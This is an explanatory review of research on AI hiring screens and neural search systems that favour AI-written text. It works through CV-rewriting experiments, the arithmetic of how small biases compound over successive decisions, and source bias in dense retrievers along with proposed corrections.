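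The evaluators rewarded resemblance to the job advertisement far more than any other feature of a letter. Measurable features of the text accounted for almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the identity of the writing model did. At least in cover letters, a model's recognition of its own or a rival's work can therefore explain little more. So Denise could recover some of the advantage without AI by borrowing the advertisement's wording.

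Pagan and colleagues call their displacement figures "almost certainly lower bounds", because people who use no AI should face a larger gap than people with a poor tool. The claim is plausible, but it rests on *AI–AI bias* and on Xu and colleagues, whose evaluators had no CV to read. Including the CV cut the largest advantage between tools by nearly three-quarters, and it might also shrink the gap between AI and human letters.

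### When the rewriting adds claims

Many applicants have AI rewrite the CV itself, not just the cover letter. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) simulated this with real CVs and job postings from before ChatGPT, in eight occupations. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, rewrote the CVs over ten rounds to fit the postings. The study used a score of how similar each CV was to the posting in place of the employer's screening software.

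A single round of CV rewriting replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. It also made competing CVs more alike. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained something the original CV did not support. After Pappalardo replaced or removed this material, nearly all the apparent improvement in how well the CVs matched the job disappeared, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places.

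On this evidence, the applicants most at risk are those who won't embellish, including people who use AI but check their drafts. Denise never got the score gain from AI, and her neighbor loses most of it if she deletes every claim she can't support.

The displacement figure shows that rewriting makes a similarity ranking fragile, but it doesn't measure how much an unassisted person loses to assisted rivals. The simulation has many applicants optimizing for the same posting, so much of the movement may be among people who all use AI. The original top five were also the candidates whose unaided wording was closest to the posting, not necessarily the best five for the job.

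### Why the estimates differ so much

The three experiments measure different things, so their results can all be right. Xu and colleagues offered a choice between descriptions of the same people, with no other basis for choosing. Pagan and colleagues compared AI tools with one another and supplied the facts in a CV. Pappalardo let the facts change and used a score that rises with resemblance to the job posting.

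The effect also depends on whether a model is asked to choose between CVs or to score them. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models, found that all four evaluators picked the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. A forced choice can thus depend on something as trivial as the order of the CVs. Scores change more gradually. One evaluator's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. But the audit also found that a model may change a score without changing its shortlist recommendation. A small penalty for unassisted prose might therefore make no difference to most applicants but keep a few who are close to the cutoff from getting an interview.

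*Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) describes a live recruiting pilot in which a model received the job posting and the candidate's CV, then assessed particular features, such as skills and certifications. Recruiters recorded the model's mistakes, and the developers revised three of its prompts. This setup resembles Pagan and colleagues' combined condition more than a contest between two summaries, but one pilot can't establish how the whole market screens candidates.

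For unassisted applicants, the shortlisting gaps in Xu and colleagues' simulation are best treated as a high estimate. The low estimate is harder to set because the figure of 1.8 in 25 comes from a comparison between AI tools. The most useful experiment would give an evaluator the job posting and the full CV, and vary only whether the candidate or a model wrote the cover letter.

### Evidence from actual hiring

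Studies of real labor markets measure what employers do, but they don't isolate an AI evaluator's preference for AI-written prose. Xu and colleagues cite work by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, who found that algorithmic help with writing CVs improved the writing and increased hiring. This advantage for people with help could come entirely from clearer writing, which would appeal to a human employer too.

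Giving AI to everyone may have a different effect from giving it to only some people. According to Pagan and colleagues, Wiles and Horton found that giving generative AI to both sides of a market increased the number of applications without making matching more efficient. Galdin and Silbert estimated that high-ability workers on Freelancer.com were hired 19% less often as AI made written applications less informative. This hurt high-ability workers whether or not they used AI.

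Human recruiters may also have the opposite preference from the software. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had taken for AI. Applicants seem to feel both pressures. *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) reports that some are rewriting their applications to get past AI screeners, while the young job seekers in *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (2026) are rewriting theirs because they fear sounding like AI.

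Recruiters might therefore favor Denise's own prose, making up for some of the disadvantage it gave her with the software. But this helps her only if her application gets past the first screen.

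## How do small disadvantages multiply over successive decisions?

Small disadvantages multiply when a person must get through several decisions in a row and each one adds a new bias. If each of five stages cuts unassisted people's chances by a tenth relative to those of AI-assisted people, their chance of passing all five is 59% of the AI-assisted group's. The gap grows much less, and can close, when later stages are fair or when one success in many attempts is enough. Experiments on AI evaluators have mostly looked at one decision at a time, so the case for compounding relies on arithmetic, simulations and older research on sex and race discrimination.

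### Several stages in a row

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who pass a selection. The impact ratio is the unassisted group's selection rate divided by the AI-assisted group's, so it equals 1 when both groups pass at the same rate.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group enter a process with five stages. At every stage, 50% of the remaining AI-assisted people pass, but only 45% of the remaining unassisted people do. The impact ratio at each stage is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.9. After five stages:

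- AI-assisted people left: 1,000 × 0.50⁵ ≈ 31
- Unassisted people left: 1,000 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 18
- Overall impact ratio: 0.45⁵ ÷ 0.50⁵ = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

In general, an impact ratio of r at each of k stages gives an overall ratio of rᵏ.

| Impact ratio at each stage | After 3 stages | After 5 stages | After 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

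Multiplying the ratios is valid as long as each ratio includes only the people still in the process. The assumption that the ratio stays at 0.9 from one stage to the next is doubtful, because the people who pass a biased stage are no longer typical of their group.

A single job application may also involve fewer than five AI decisions. The ICO found that automated tools were used mostly at the start of recruitment, so Denise might face one or two AI decisions before a person takes over, which would make her overall ratio 0.9 or 0.81. A chain of five is easier to imagine over a career, where an internship leads to a first job and the first job leads to a better one.

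Bias is especially harmful at the start of the process, however. Xu and colleagues describe hiring as a funnel in which early mistakes have unequal consequences. If the software passes a weak candidate, the employer wastes an interview and may make a worse hire, but if it rejects a good one, nobody at a later stage can correct the mistake.

### Strict cut-offs

A single decision can disadvantage unassisted people as much as several decisions if few people pass it. Suppose that scores for assisted and unassisted applicants follow bell curves with the same spread, and that AI help adds 0.2 standard deviations to a score. About two-thirds of the scores on a bell curve are within one standard deviation of the average. The help would lift an average applicant from the 50th percentile of unassisted people to the 58th.

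To find the impact ratio, take the cut-off c that a given share of unassisted people exceed. An AI-assisted person clears it with an unaided score of only c − 0.2. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the ratio is:

(1 − Φ(c)) ÷ (1 − Φ(c − 0.2))

| Unassisted people who pass | Cut-off, in standard deviations above their average | AI-assisted people who pass | Impact ratio |
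|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 57.9% | 50 ÷ 57.9 = 0.86 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 14.0% | 10 ÷ 14.0 = 0.72 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.67% | 1 ÷ 1.67 = 0.60 |

The bonus is the same in every row, but it matters more at a high cut-off because a bell curve thins out quickly there, so there are many people just below the cut-off compared with the number above it. A recruitment drive with 10,000 applications for 100 places, like the ICO's example, is close to the last row. In that case, one biased score would disadvantage unassisted people about as much as five separate stages, each with a ratio of 0.9.

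These figures depend on how spread out the scores are. Pappalardo found that AI rewriting made competing CVs more alike, and if it also made their scores more alike, fewer AI-assisted people would get exceptional ones. With the same bonus but a spread 10% smaller in the AI-assisted group, the impact ratio is 0.85 when half the unassisted people pass and 0.87 when 10% pass. When only 1% pass, it is 1.10, meaning unassisted people do slightly better. So a difference in average scores isn't enough to predict who wins the most competitive places.

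### Knockout contests

An evaluator might instead compare entries in pairs and keep the winners. Suppose half the entrants are unassisted, the pairing is random, and AI-assisted entrants win 60% of their contests with unassisted ones. Out of 100 pairs in the first round, about 25 contain two unassisted entrants, 50 are mixed and 25 contain two AI-assisted entrants. Unassisted entrants win 25 + (50 × 0.4) = 45 of these contests, so their share falls from 50% to 45%.

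For any share p at the start of a round, the share at the end is:

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.4

Putting each answer back into the formula gives the answer for the next round. The last column uses 0.3 instead of 0.4 to show the result if AI-assisted entrants win 70% of mixed pairs.

| Round | Unassisted share if AI-assisted entrants win 60% | Unassisted share if they win 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
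| 1 | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 35% | 22% |
| 4 | 31% | 15% |
| 5 | 26% | 10% |

With 1,024 entrants, 32 remain after five rounds. In the milder case, eight or nine of those 32 are unassisted. An unassisted entrant has about a 1.7% chance of getting that far, compared with 4.6% for an AI-assisted one.

Win rates of 60% to 70% match the middle assumption for close contests and are probably too high for rivals who differ in more than their prose. The calculation also treats every round as independent, with the same odds. But an unassisted entrant who has beaten four rivals is probably better than average and should win more than 40% of later mixed contests.

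### When the gap stops growing

If an employer stores Denise's first score and checks it again at each stage, only the strictest cut-off matters. With the same bonus of 0.2 standard deviations, if 10% of unassisted people pass all five stages, using one score throughout gives an overall impact ratio of 0.72, the same as a single decision. Five separate scores, each with its own random variation and its own bonus, give about 0.58.

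A fair stage can cancel the effect of an earlier biased one. Suppose each group has 100 people, one at each merit score from 1 to 100. A screen adds ten points to the AI-assisted group's scores and passes everyone above 60, so 50 AI-assisted people and 40 unassisted people pass, an impact ratio of 0.8. A fair interviewer then accepts everyone whose true merit is above 75, which is 25 people from each group. The overall ratio is 1 because the ten unassisted people the bias removed would have failed the interview anyway.

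The repair is only partial if the interview is easier. With a cut-off of 55, the interviewer takes 45 AI-assisted people and 40 unassisted ones, a ratio of 0.89. The repair also fails if the screen measures merit poorly. If the screen had rejected a random fifth of the unassisted group and nobody else, five of that group's 25 strongest people would never reach the interview.

Employees who review only the applications that software has passed can't restore a rejected one. If they also check the rejections and reverse half of those caused by the bias, the unassisted pass rate in the five-stage example rises from 45% to 47.5% at each stage. The impact ratio at each stage then rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and the overall ratio from 0.59 to 0.77. But human reviewers may share the software's preference, as the raters in *AI-AI Bias* did for GPT-4's abstracts, in which case a human stage could add to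 the disadvantage.

Denise can apply for many jobs but needs only one. Suppose each application gives an AI-assisted person a 10% chance of an offer and gives her a 9% chance. If each application has a chance q of producing an offer, independent of the others, the chance of at least one offer from n applications is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Applications | AI-assisted person gets an offer | Denise gets an offer | Ratio |
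|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 0.94 |
| 30 | 96% | 94% | 0.98 |

Even if every job had five biased stages and her chance of an offer were only 5.9%, 30 applications would give her an 84% chance of at least one offer. She would spend more time applying, since she would need an average of 17 applications per offer instead of ten, and she might have to take a worse job. The 84% figure also assumes that the outcomes of her applications are independent. If all 30 employers buy their screening from one vendor, her chance of getting any offer may be little higher than 5.9%.

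Biases in opposite directions can cancel out between groups and still harm individuals. If software passes unassisted applicants at 0.8 times the rate of AI-assisted ones, and recruiters then pass them at 1.25 times the rate, both groups have the same overall pass rate, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Something like this could happen if software favors AI prose and recruiters turn away applications that look AI-written. The software would still have rejected some good unassisted applicants, and the recruiters some good AI-assisted ones.

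### Fair stages can make an unfair process

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that a series of decisions can be unfair overall even when each decision is fair on its own. Suppose two screens each pass half of the AI-assisted candidates and half of the unassisted ones. Both screens pass the same AI-assisted people, but their results for unassisted people are independent. An employer who requires candidates to pass both screens will accept 50% of the AI-assisted group and 25% of the unassisted group. If passing either screen were enough, the unassisted group would have the advantage, at 75% to 50%. An auditor who checked each screen separately would find nothing wrong in either case.

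Corrections at a single stage can fail for similar reasons. Xu and colleagues cite work by Farajollahzadeh and others on the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview candidates from underrepresented groups. The rule can backfire when interviews are scarce and employers have unreliable information about candidates beforehand. They also cite Baek and others, who found that choosing better whom to interview can substantially increase total hires when many firms compete. Both results suggest testing a remedy for AI-favoring bias on the whole hiring process, including the stages that don't involve AI.

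### What the promotion simulations found

In the best-known demonstration of compounding, *Male-Female Differences* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996) simulated a company with eight levels in which men and women differed only through a small bias against women in performance ratings. When sex explained 1% of the variation in ratings, women ended up with 35% of the top-level jobs. When it explained 5%, they ended up with 29%. For two groups of equal size, 1% of the variation corresponds to a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the bonus in the cut-off example.

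*Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) replaced this general bias with six specific ones from earlier research, such as giving women less credit for successful projects. In its simulation, employees worked on projects that succeeded or failed at random. Success raised an employee's perceived promotability and failure lowered it, and the company regularly promoted those who ranked highest. At each promotion, a random 15% of employees at every level left.

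Without the biases, women held half the jobs at every level. With all six, men dominated the upper levels, although their average advantage in credit was only 3%. The biases that applied most often widened the gap most. Unequal access to "stretch" projects, which counted three times as much as ordinary ones, affected the top of the company but came up too rarely to change every level. The women who reached the top had better records than the men there, as one would expect if they had needed more successes to get there.

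This result seems to support the argument about AI, because an evaluator with a slight preference applies that small bias to thousands of texts. But the result depends on how the model treats ability. If n ratings add up, the average gap between the groups grows in proportion to n, while the spread from luck grows only in proportion to √n. A bias of 0.2 standard deviations in each rating therefore becomes a gap of 0.2 × √n standard deviations in the total, or one standard deviation after 25 ratings.

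The groups separate almost completely when luck is the only other difference between people, as in Du and colleagues' model, where everyone is equally good at projects. If half the variation in each rating came from lasting differences in ability, those differences would add up along with the bias, so the gap between the groups would never exceed 0.2 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.28 standard deviations, however many ratings there were. Repeated biased ratings would still harm people near a cut-off, but the groups would overlap substantially.

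The gap also widens when people must compete for promotion through more levels. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) compared a company of about 27,500 managers on seven levels with smaller ones, including one of 757 managers on five levels. Women generally held a larger share of the upper jobs in the smaller companies, where it took fewer promotions to reach the top. A 5% bias alone did not reduce women's share of upper-level jobs to 17%, the figure the researchers were trying to reproduce.

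The gaps were much larger when the bias was combined with a second barrier, the division between "line" jobs in the main business and "staff" jobs in support departments. The division alone cut the share of women among chief executives to between 25% and 30%. With the 5% bias added, the share was 5% in the large company and 10% in the small one. A biased evaluator might likewise do the most harm to people without AI who already face another obstacle, such as having few contacts.

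The original result is also less general than it looks. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald replicated the 1996 simulation in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (2024) and found that the result depends on decades of ordinary promotion rounds, a constant gap in average ratings, an equal spread of ratings within each sex, and a low, steady rate of departures unrelated to performance. The resulting gap between men and women shrank when more people left or when departures depended more on performance. Differences in the spread of ratings often had a larger cumulative effect than differences in the average.

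Not all of these conditions carry over to AI evaluators. A job seeker can go through more screenings in a month than an employee goes through promotion rounds in a decade, so the disadvantage could compound without taking decades. A constant gap is harder to assume because the preference for AI prose varies between models and tasks, and employers replace their software far more often than they change their culture.

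### Losses that carry over

The calculations so far assume that losing one contest does not affect the next. In practice, if Denise misses out on a job, her next application shows less recent experience, and she has less money for a deposit on a flat or for a better writing tool. Even if a later evaluator judges her strictly on her record, the earlier loss can still count against her.

Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer (2020), in *Race Discrimination*, argue that disparities and discrimination reinforce each other, and that a disparity in one area of life affects discrimination in others. They say economists have neglected this process. Small and Pager (2020), in *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, argue that institutions can carry past discrimination into the present even if no one there now decides to discriminate, and that minor everyday discrimination can have serious consequences.

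A simple model shows when carried-over losses become dangerous. Let each decision add a new disadvantage b, and let a fraction c of the existing gap carry over to the next decision:

next gap = b + c × current gap

Suppose each decision adds a bias of b = 0.2 standard deviations, and a fraction c = 0.5 of the existing gap carries over to the next decision. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and levels off at b ÷ (1 − c) = 0.4. With c = 0.9, it levels off at 2, which is enough to shut most of the group out of competitive places. If c is 1 or more, the gap never levels off. The long-run outcome therefore depends much more on how much of the gap carries over than on whether the initial bias is 0.1 or 0.2.

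Nobody appears to have measured c for people who lose out to AI-assisted rivals, and the research on race doesn't provide a figure to use instead. Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer find substantial evidence of discrimination but say little is known about how much of the observed disparity it causes. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) points to work by Bohren, Hull and Imas as a way to distinguish an evaluator's own bias from disadvantages that originate elsewhere in the system. Race is also a more lasting characteristic than not using AI. Denise could start using a chatbot tomorrow, which would stop new losses of this kind but wouldn't give her the experience she had missed.

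### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether small effects deserve attention because they add up. Robert Abelson argued that they do in a 1985 paper subtitled "When a Little Is a Lot". His example was baseball, where a batter's skill explains very little of what happens in one turn at bat but matters a great deal over a season. Funder and Ozer revived the argument in 2019. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow went further and called small effects the indispensable foundation of a cumulative psychology, partly because these effects can grow over time and across large populations.

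Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, agree that researchers should not dismiss an effect just because it is small, but they object that researchers have begun to assume that small effects accumulate without showing that they do. Of the 48 papers that had cited Götz and colleagues by February 2022, 31 cited them to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered reasons why the effect might not matter. Anvari and colleagues ask anyone who claims that an effect will grow to name the mechanism and explain why opposing mechanisms won't cancel it.

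Götz and colleagues supported their claim with research on the Implicit Association Test, a reaction-time test of unconscious bias. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers who use the test have neither shown that its small effects accumulate nor specified how they would.

The argument about AI is stronger on the second point than on the first, because it relies on specific mechanisms, including successive screens, strict cut-offs and lost experience, and each has a formula that data could contradict. Habituation, one of the opposing mechanisms that Anvari and colleagues list, also looks weak in this case. People often respond less to a stimulus as they get used to it, but an unchanged model's preference for AI prose should not weaken after a thousand CVs.

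Other opposing mechanisms are more plausible. People change their behavior when they notice a disadvantage. Denise, for example, can borrow the wording of a job advertisement or start using AI. Employers who notice that they are missing good candidates can change their software. *From bias to exclusion* (Martell, Emrich and Robison-Cox, 2012) sets out a theory of how small biases in ratings produce segregation across a whole organization, but we can't infer from a theory about women's careers how quickly applicants and employers would adapt to AI.

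Employers could run a first test with their hiring records if applicants said whether they had used AI. If the disadvantage compounds as it does in the promotion simulations, the share of unassisted applicants should fall at each stage, and those who remain should be increasingly better qualified than their AI-assisted rivals.

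## Do search systems rank AI-written text above human writing?

Many search systems rank AI-written text above human writing, usually by a modest margin. When a human passage and an AI rewrite with the same meaning compete for the same query, systems trained in the standard way give the rewrite about 55% of the top five places, weighted toward the higher ones. Systems trained in other ways can favor either version. These results come from test collections, so they don't show how much visibility human writing has lost on the live web.

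### How a neural retriever ranks passages

Older search systems score a text by how well its words match the query's, ignoring word order and giving rare words more weight. BM25 is the best-known example. Suppose Denise publishes a guide on her website called "What to do when a client won't pay". If the guide never uses the words "overdue" or "invoice", such a system won't find it when someone searches for "overdue invoice".

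A neural retriever uses a language model called an encoder to turn the query into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often 768 of them. The same encoder or a second one turns each passage in the collection into a vector too. The retriever then multiplies each number in the query's vector by the number in the same position in the passage's vector and adds up the results. This sum, called the dot product, is the passage's score.

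If each vector had two numbers instead of 768, the query might be (2, 1), Denise's guide (3, 1) and a chatbot's rewrite of her guide (3, 1.5). The guide would score 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and the rewrite 2 × 3 + 1 × 1.5 = 7.5. If the first number stands for the topic and the second for the polish of the prose, the rewrite ranks first even though it adds no information. Real vectors are more complicated, but even a tiny difference in score can decide the order. Many AI systems that answer questions also depend on this step to retrieve the passages they write their answers from.

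### The first reports of source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) coined the term "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had a language model rewrite every passage in two collections of human text, one of scientific abstracts and one of Wikipedia passages. The prompt asked only for a rewrite and did not include the search queries, so the model could not tailor its text to them. They then combined the human and AI versions in one collection and ran the original queries on it.

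The table shows how often a relevant passage of each kind came first for 300 queries about scientific claims, with rewrites by Llama 2.

| System | Type | Human passage first | AI rewrite first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE | Neural retriever | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B | Neural retriever | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever | Neural retriever | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| monoT5 | Neural re-ranker | 19.7% | 39.7% |

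A re-ranker is a slower model that reorders the best results of a first search. BM25 favored human text, but a re-ranker applied to its top 100 results reversed that bias and put the AI version first twice as often.

The rewrites were about as relevant as the human versions. When ANCE searched each collection separately, it put a relevant passage first for 38.7% of queries in the human collection and 41.0% in the AI one. People also compared 50 scientific pairs and 50 Wikipedia pairs without knowing who had written which version. By majority vote, they found the two versions equally relevant in every scientific pair and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs. The judges were the researchers and their colleagues, but such a one-sided result makes a real difference in relevance unlikely.

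### Thirteen retrievers on 14 datasets

The retrievers in the first study had all learned from similar data, so it was unclear whether neural search is biased in general. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers from three families on 14 datasets of paired human and AI passages.

Their measure is based on who wrote the top five results, regardless of relevance. The result in place i gets a weight of 1 ÷ log₂(1 + i), so the five places count for 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. The bias is the human share of the total weight minus the AI share, and it ranges from −1 when all five results are AI-written to +1 when all five are human-written. If AI passages hold the first, third and fifth places, their share is 64%, the human share is 36%, and the bias is −0.28.

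| Family | How it learned | Cases in which AI text came out ahead | Range of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance-supervised (5 retrievers) | From queries paired with passages marked as relevant | 70 of 70 | −0.34 to −0.01 |
| General-purpose (5) | From mixed data for many language tasks | 29 of 70 | −0.24 to +0.64 |
| Unsupervised (3) | From text without relevance labels | 16 of 42 | −0.35 to +0.43 |

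The relevance-supervised retrievers are the only family with a consistent preference, and it favors AI text. Their bias averages about −0.10, which means AI text gets 55% of the exposure and human text gets 45%, an impact ratio of 0.82.

Some of that gap comes from length. The AI rewrites were mostly shorter than the originals, and neural retrievers tend to favor short passages. Huang and colleagues therefore had another model write versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the human ones. The relevance-supervised retrievers still favored AI text in 64 of 70 cases, but their average bias fell to about −0.05. The extra length put the AI text at a disadvantage, so the bias at equal length probably lies between the two averages.

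The preference also appears with text from a newer model. When Huang and colleagues replaced the Llama 2 passages in five datasets with rewrites by Qwen3-32B, all five relevance-supervised retrievers favored the AI text on every dataset.

### What standard training does to an unbiased retriever

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries and passages marked as relevant. The retrievers favored AI text in 16 of 42 cases before this training and in 38 afterwards. On MS MARCO's own passages, Contriever went from a strong preference for human text (+0.28) to almost none (+0.01), and SimCSE went from favoring human text (+0.38) to slightly favoring AI text (−0.05). A few results moved the other way. For example, training nearly removed Contriever's strong preference for AI text on one dataset (−0.27).

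The proposed explanation is that retrievers learn the bias from their training examples. A retriever is trained to score the passage marked as relevant above other passages, known as negatives. In MS MARCO, the marked passages tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection and use slightly more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that has learned to treat these traits as signs of relevance will give the rewrites higher scores.

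Huang and colleagues show mathematically why this happens. For a given query, the score that best separates marked passages from negatives is, apart from a constant:

log(P(content | marked) ÷ P(content | negative)) + log(P(style | content, marked) ÷ P(style | content, negative))

The second term is zero only if style gives no extra clue once the content is known. Suppose that among passages with the same content, 60% of the marked ones and 40% of the negatives are polished. Polished prose then adds log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41 to the score, and plain prose subtracts the same amount. Style alone would put Denise's guide 0.81 behind its rewrite.

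Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also found that training creates the preference, but that it can favor either AI-written text or human writing. They trained Contriever in different ways and tested it on the Wikipedia passages from the first study.

| Contriever's training | Human passage first | AI rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled text only | 23.5% | 19.6% |
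| Then MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Then the human Wikipedia passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Then AI rewrites of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

A retriever that learns from labeled examples seems to pick up whatever style the relevant ones share. This training does not in itself make it favor AI text, since the human Wikipedia passages had the opposite effect. That result may not hold for other collections, because Contriever was tested on the same collection it had learned from.

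### Do retrievers reward predictable text?

An earlier explanation relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. AI prose usually has low perplexity. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite passages with varying randomness in its word choice. ANCE gave the more predictable versions higher relevance scores, although the versions had almost the same meaning.

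Wang and colleagues then estimated the effect of perplexity for six retrievers on three datasets. Lower perplexity significantly raised the score in 10 of the 18 cases. Their method used the source of each passage, human or AI, to predict its perplexity, and used the predicted perplexity to explain its score. This assumes that the source affects the score only through perplexity. If AI rewrites also score higher because they are shorter or use more specific words, the estimated effect of perplexity wrongly includes that gain.

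Two later tests suggest that perplexity explains little by itself. Xion and Nejdl measured it with each retriever's own encoder and checked whether the more predictable passage in a pair also got the higher relevance score. It did about half the time, as it would by chance, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on the scientific abstracts. Huang and colleagues found correlations of −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, which means perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. An effect that small can still decide a near tie, but predictability seems to be one feature of a favored style rather than the whole cause.

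The perplexity theory also implies that a retriever with a better grasp of language should be both more accurate and more biased. BGE, a general-purpose retriever, is a counterexample in the newer results. Its accuracy averaged 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 and its bias averaged −0.01, while DRAGON, a relevance-supervised retriever, averaged 0.59 for accuracy and −0.10 for bias. BGE still favored AI text on half the datasets, but an accurate retriever evidently doesn't have to favor it consistently.

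### Word matching and AI-written queries

BM25's preference for human text in the first study may have depended on who wrote the queries. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 to rewrite the passages in eight datasets and GPT-4 to rephrase the queries. Four word-matching systems favored human passages for the human-written queries and AI passages for the GPT-4 versions. These systems favor whichever passages are worded more like the query.

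Word matching therefore helps Denise only when her readers type their own searches. If a client asks an AI assistant for help and the assistant writes the query, word matching may favor AI-written guides instead.

### AI relevance judges

Developers also use language models to judge how well a passage answers a query, which lets them test a search system without paying people to label every result. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing has used such judges alongside human labelers since late 2022.

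Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a judge of this kind prefers AI text. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites did not get higher grades, and slightly more of them got low ones. The re-ranker RankT5 also gave most passages nearly the same score before and after rewriting, with about as many small gains as losses. This counts against a general bias in neural ranking, although the test covered only one judge and one rewriting model. The judge also graded each passage alone and never compared the two versions directly.

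The judge did strongly favor search systems built on language models. Balog and colleagues created a nearly ideal ranking by sorting the results by human relevance labels. Measured against those labels, this ranking scored 0.89 and the best AI-based ranker scored 0.75. The Gemini judge reversed the order, giving the nearly ideal ranking 0.86 and the AI-based ranker 0.95.

Human authors could lose from this even if the judge treats human and AI prose equally. A company that relies on such a judge may choose an AI-based ranker over a better alternative, and that ranker may have source bias. If developers also train rankers on the judge's labels, each new ranker learns to match those labels, so a high score from the judge is weak evidence that the ranker serves readers better.

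### Could the bias feed on itself?

A higher rank could bring AI text more clicks and more citations in AI answers, which would encourage people to publish more of it. Developers would then train new retrievers on a collection with more AI text, and those retrievers could favor it more strongly. Huang and colleagues cite work by Chen and others and by Zhou and others on how retrieval could amplify AI text in this way.

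The evidence is strongest for the last step. Xion and Nejdl tested eight combinations of retriever and dataset, and in seven of them, training on AI rewrites produced a preference for AI text. AI text also appears to be spreading. Balog and colleagues cite estimates that by late 2024, AI assistance was detectable in up to 18% of consumer complaints about finance and 24% of corporate press releases. Those figures don't measure how much AI text search engines show or AI answers cite. None of the retrieval experiments measured clicks, so it remains an assumption that higher rankings lead to more AI publishing.

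If a collection is half AI-written and half human-written, a 55% to 45% split in exposure gives each AI passage 1.22 times the exposure of a human one. At the same ratio, AI passages in a collection that is 20% AI-written would get (20 × 1.22) ÷ (20 × 1.22 + 80) = 23% of the exposure. If people then replaced the whole collection in proportion to exposure, 23% of the next one would be AI-written, and the share would rise again with each replacement. The second row uses the smaller bias from the test with longer AI passages.

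| Exposure of an AI passage relative to a human one | Collection replaced each round | AI share at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | All | 20% | 41% | 65% |
| 1.11 | All | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 1.22 | One-tenth | 20% | 22% | 24% |

Old pages stay online, so the last row may be the most realistic, and in that row ranking bias has little effect over ten rounds. Retraining on AI text could increase the bias and so speed up the loop. But AI text is so cheap to produce that its share could grow much faster than this even without ranking bias.

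### What a human author would lose

An individual author could suffer long before the whole web changed. In the standard test, a model rewrites a person's work and the copy competes with the original, which closely resembles plagiarism. If a copy pushes Denise's guide from first place to second, the weight of her position falls from 1 to 0.63. These weights are a convention, not measured clicks, but if she did lose visitors, she could also lose clients. An AI assistant that retrieves only the copy would have no reason to credit her.

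Wang and colleagues fear that authors will lose the motivation to write and that the supply of original content may collapse. Dai and colleagues warn that human writing could gradually become hard to find. Both are predictions, and neither study observed authors. Denise could herself have a chatbot rewrite the guide to protect her rank, which would be another form of gate tax.

### How far do the fixes work?

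Wang and colleagues estimate how much a retriever raises each passage's score for being predictable, then subtract that amount. This takes only 128 training examples and no retraining of the retriever. Accuracy usually fell by less than two points out of 100, but the method often corrected too little or too much. They measured the gap between the human and AI scores as a percentage of the two scores' average. For a BERT retriever on biomedical articles, the correction shrank a 40% gap in favor of AI to 18%, while accuracy fell from 54 to 46. On scientific papers, it turned a 3% gap in favor of AI into a 29% gap in favor of human text.

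Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training examples instead. They used only passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries as the negatives. The positives and negatives then came from the same polished pool, so polish no longer helped to tell them apart. Average bias shrank from −0.10 under the standard method to −0.02, while average accuracy fell from 0.493 to 0.475. Search companies may be reluctant to accept even that small loss, since it affects every user.

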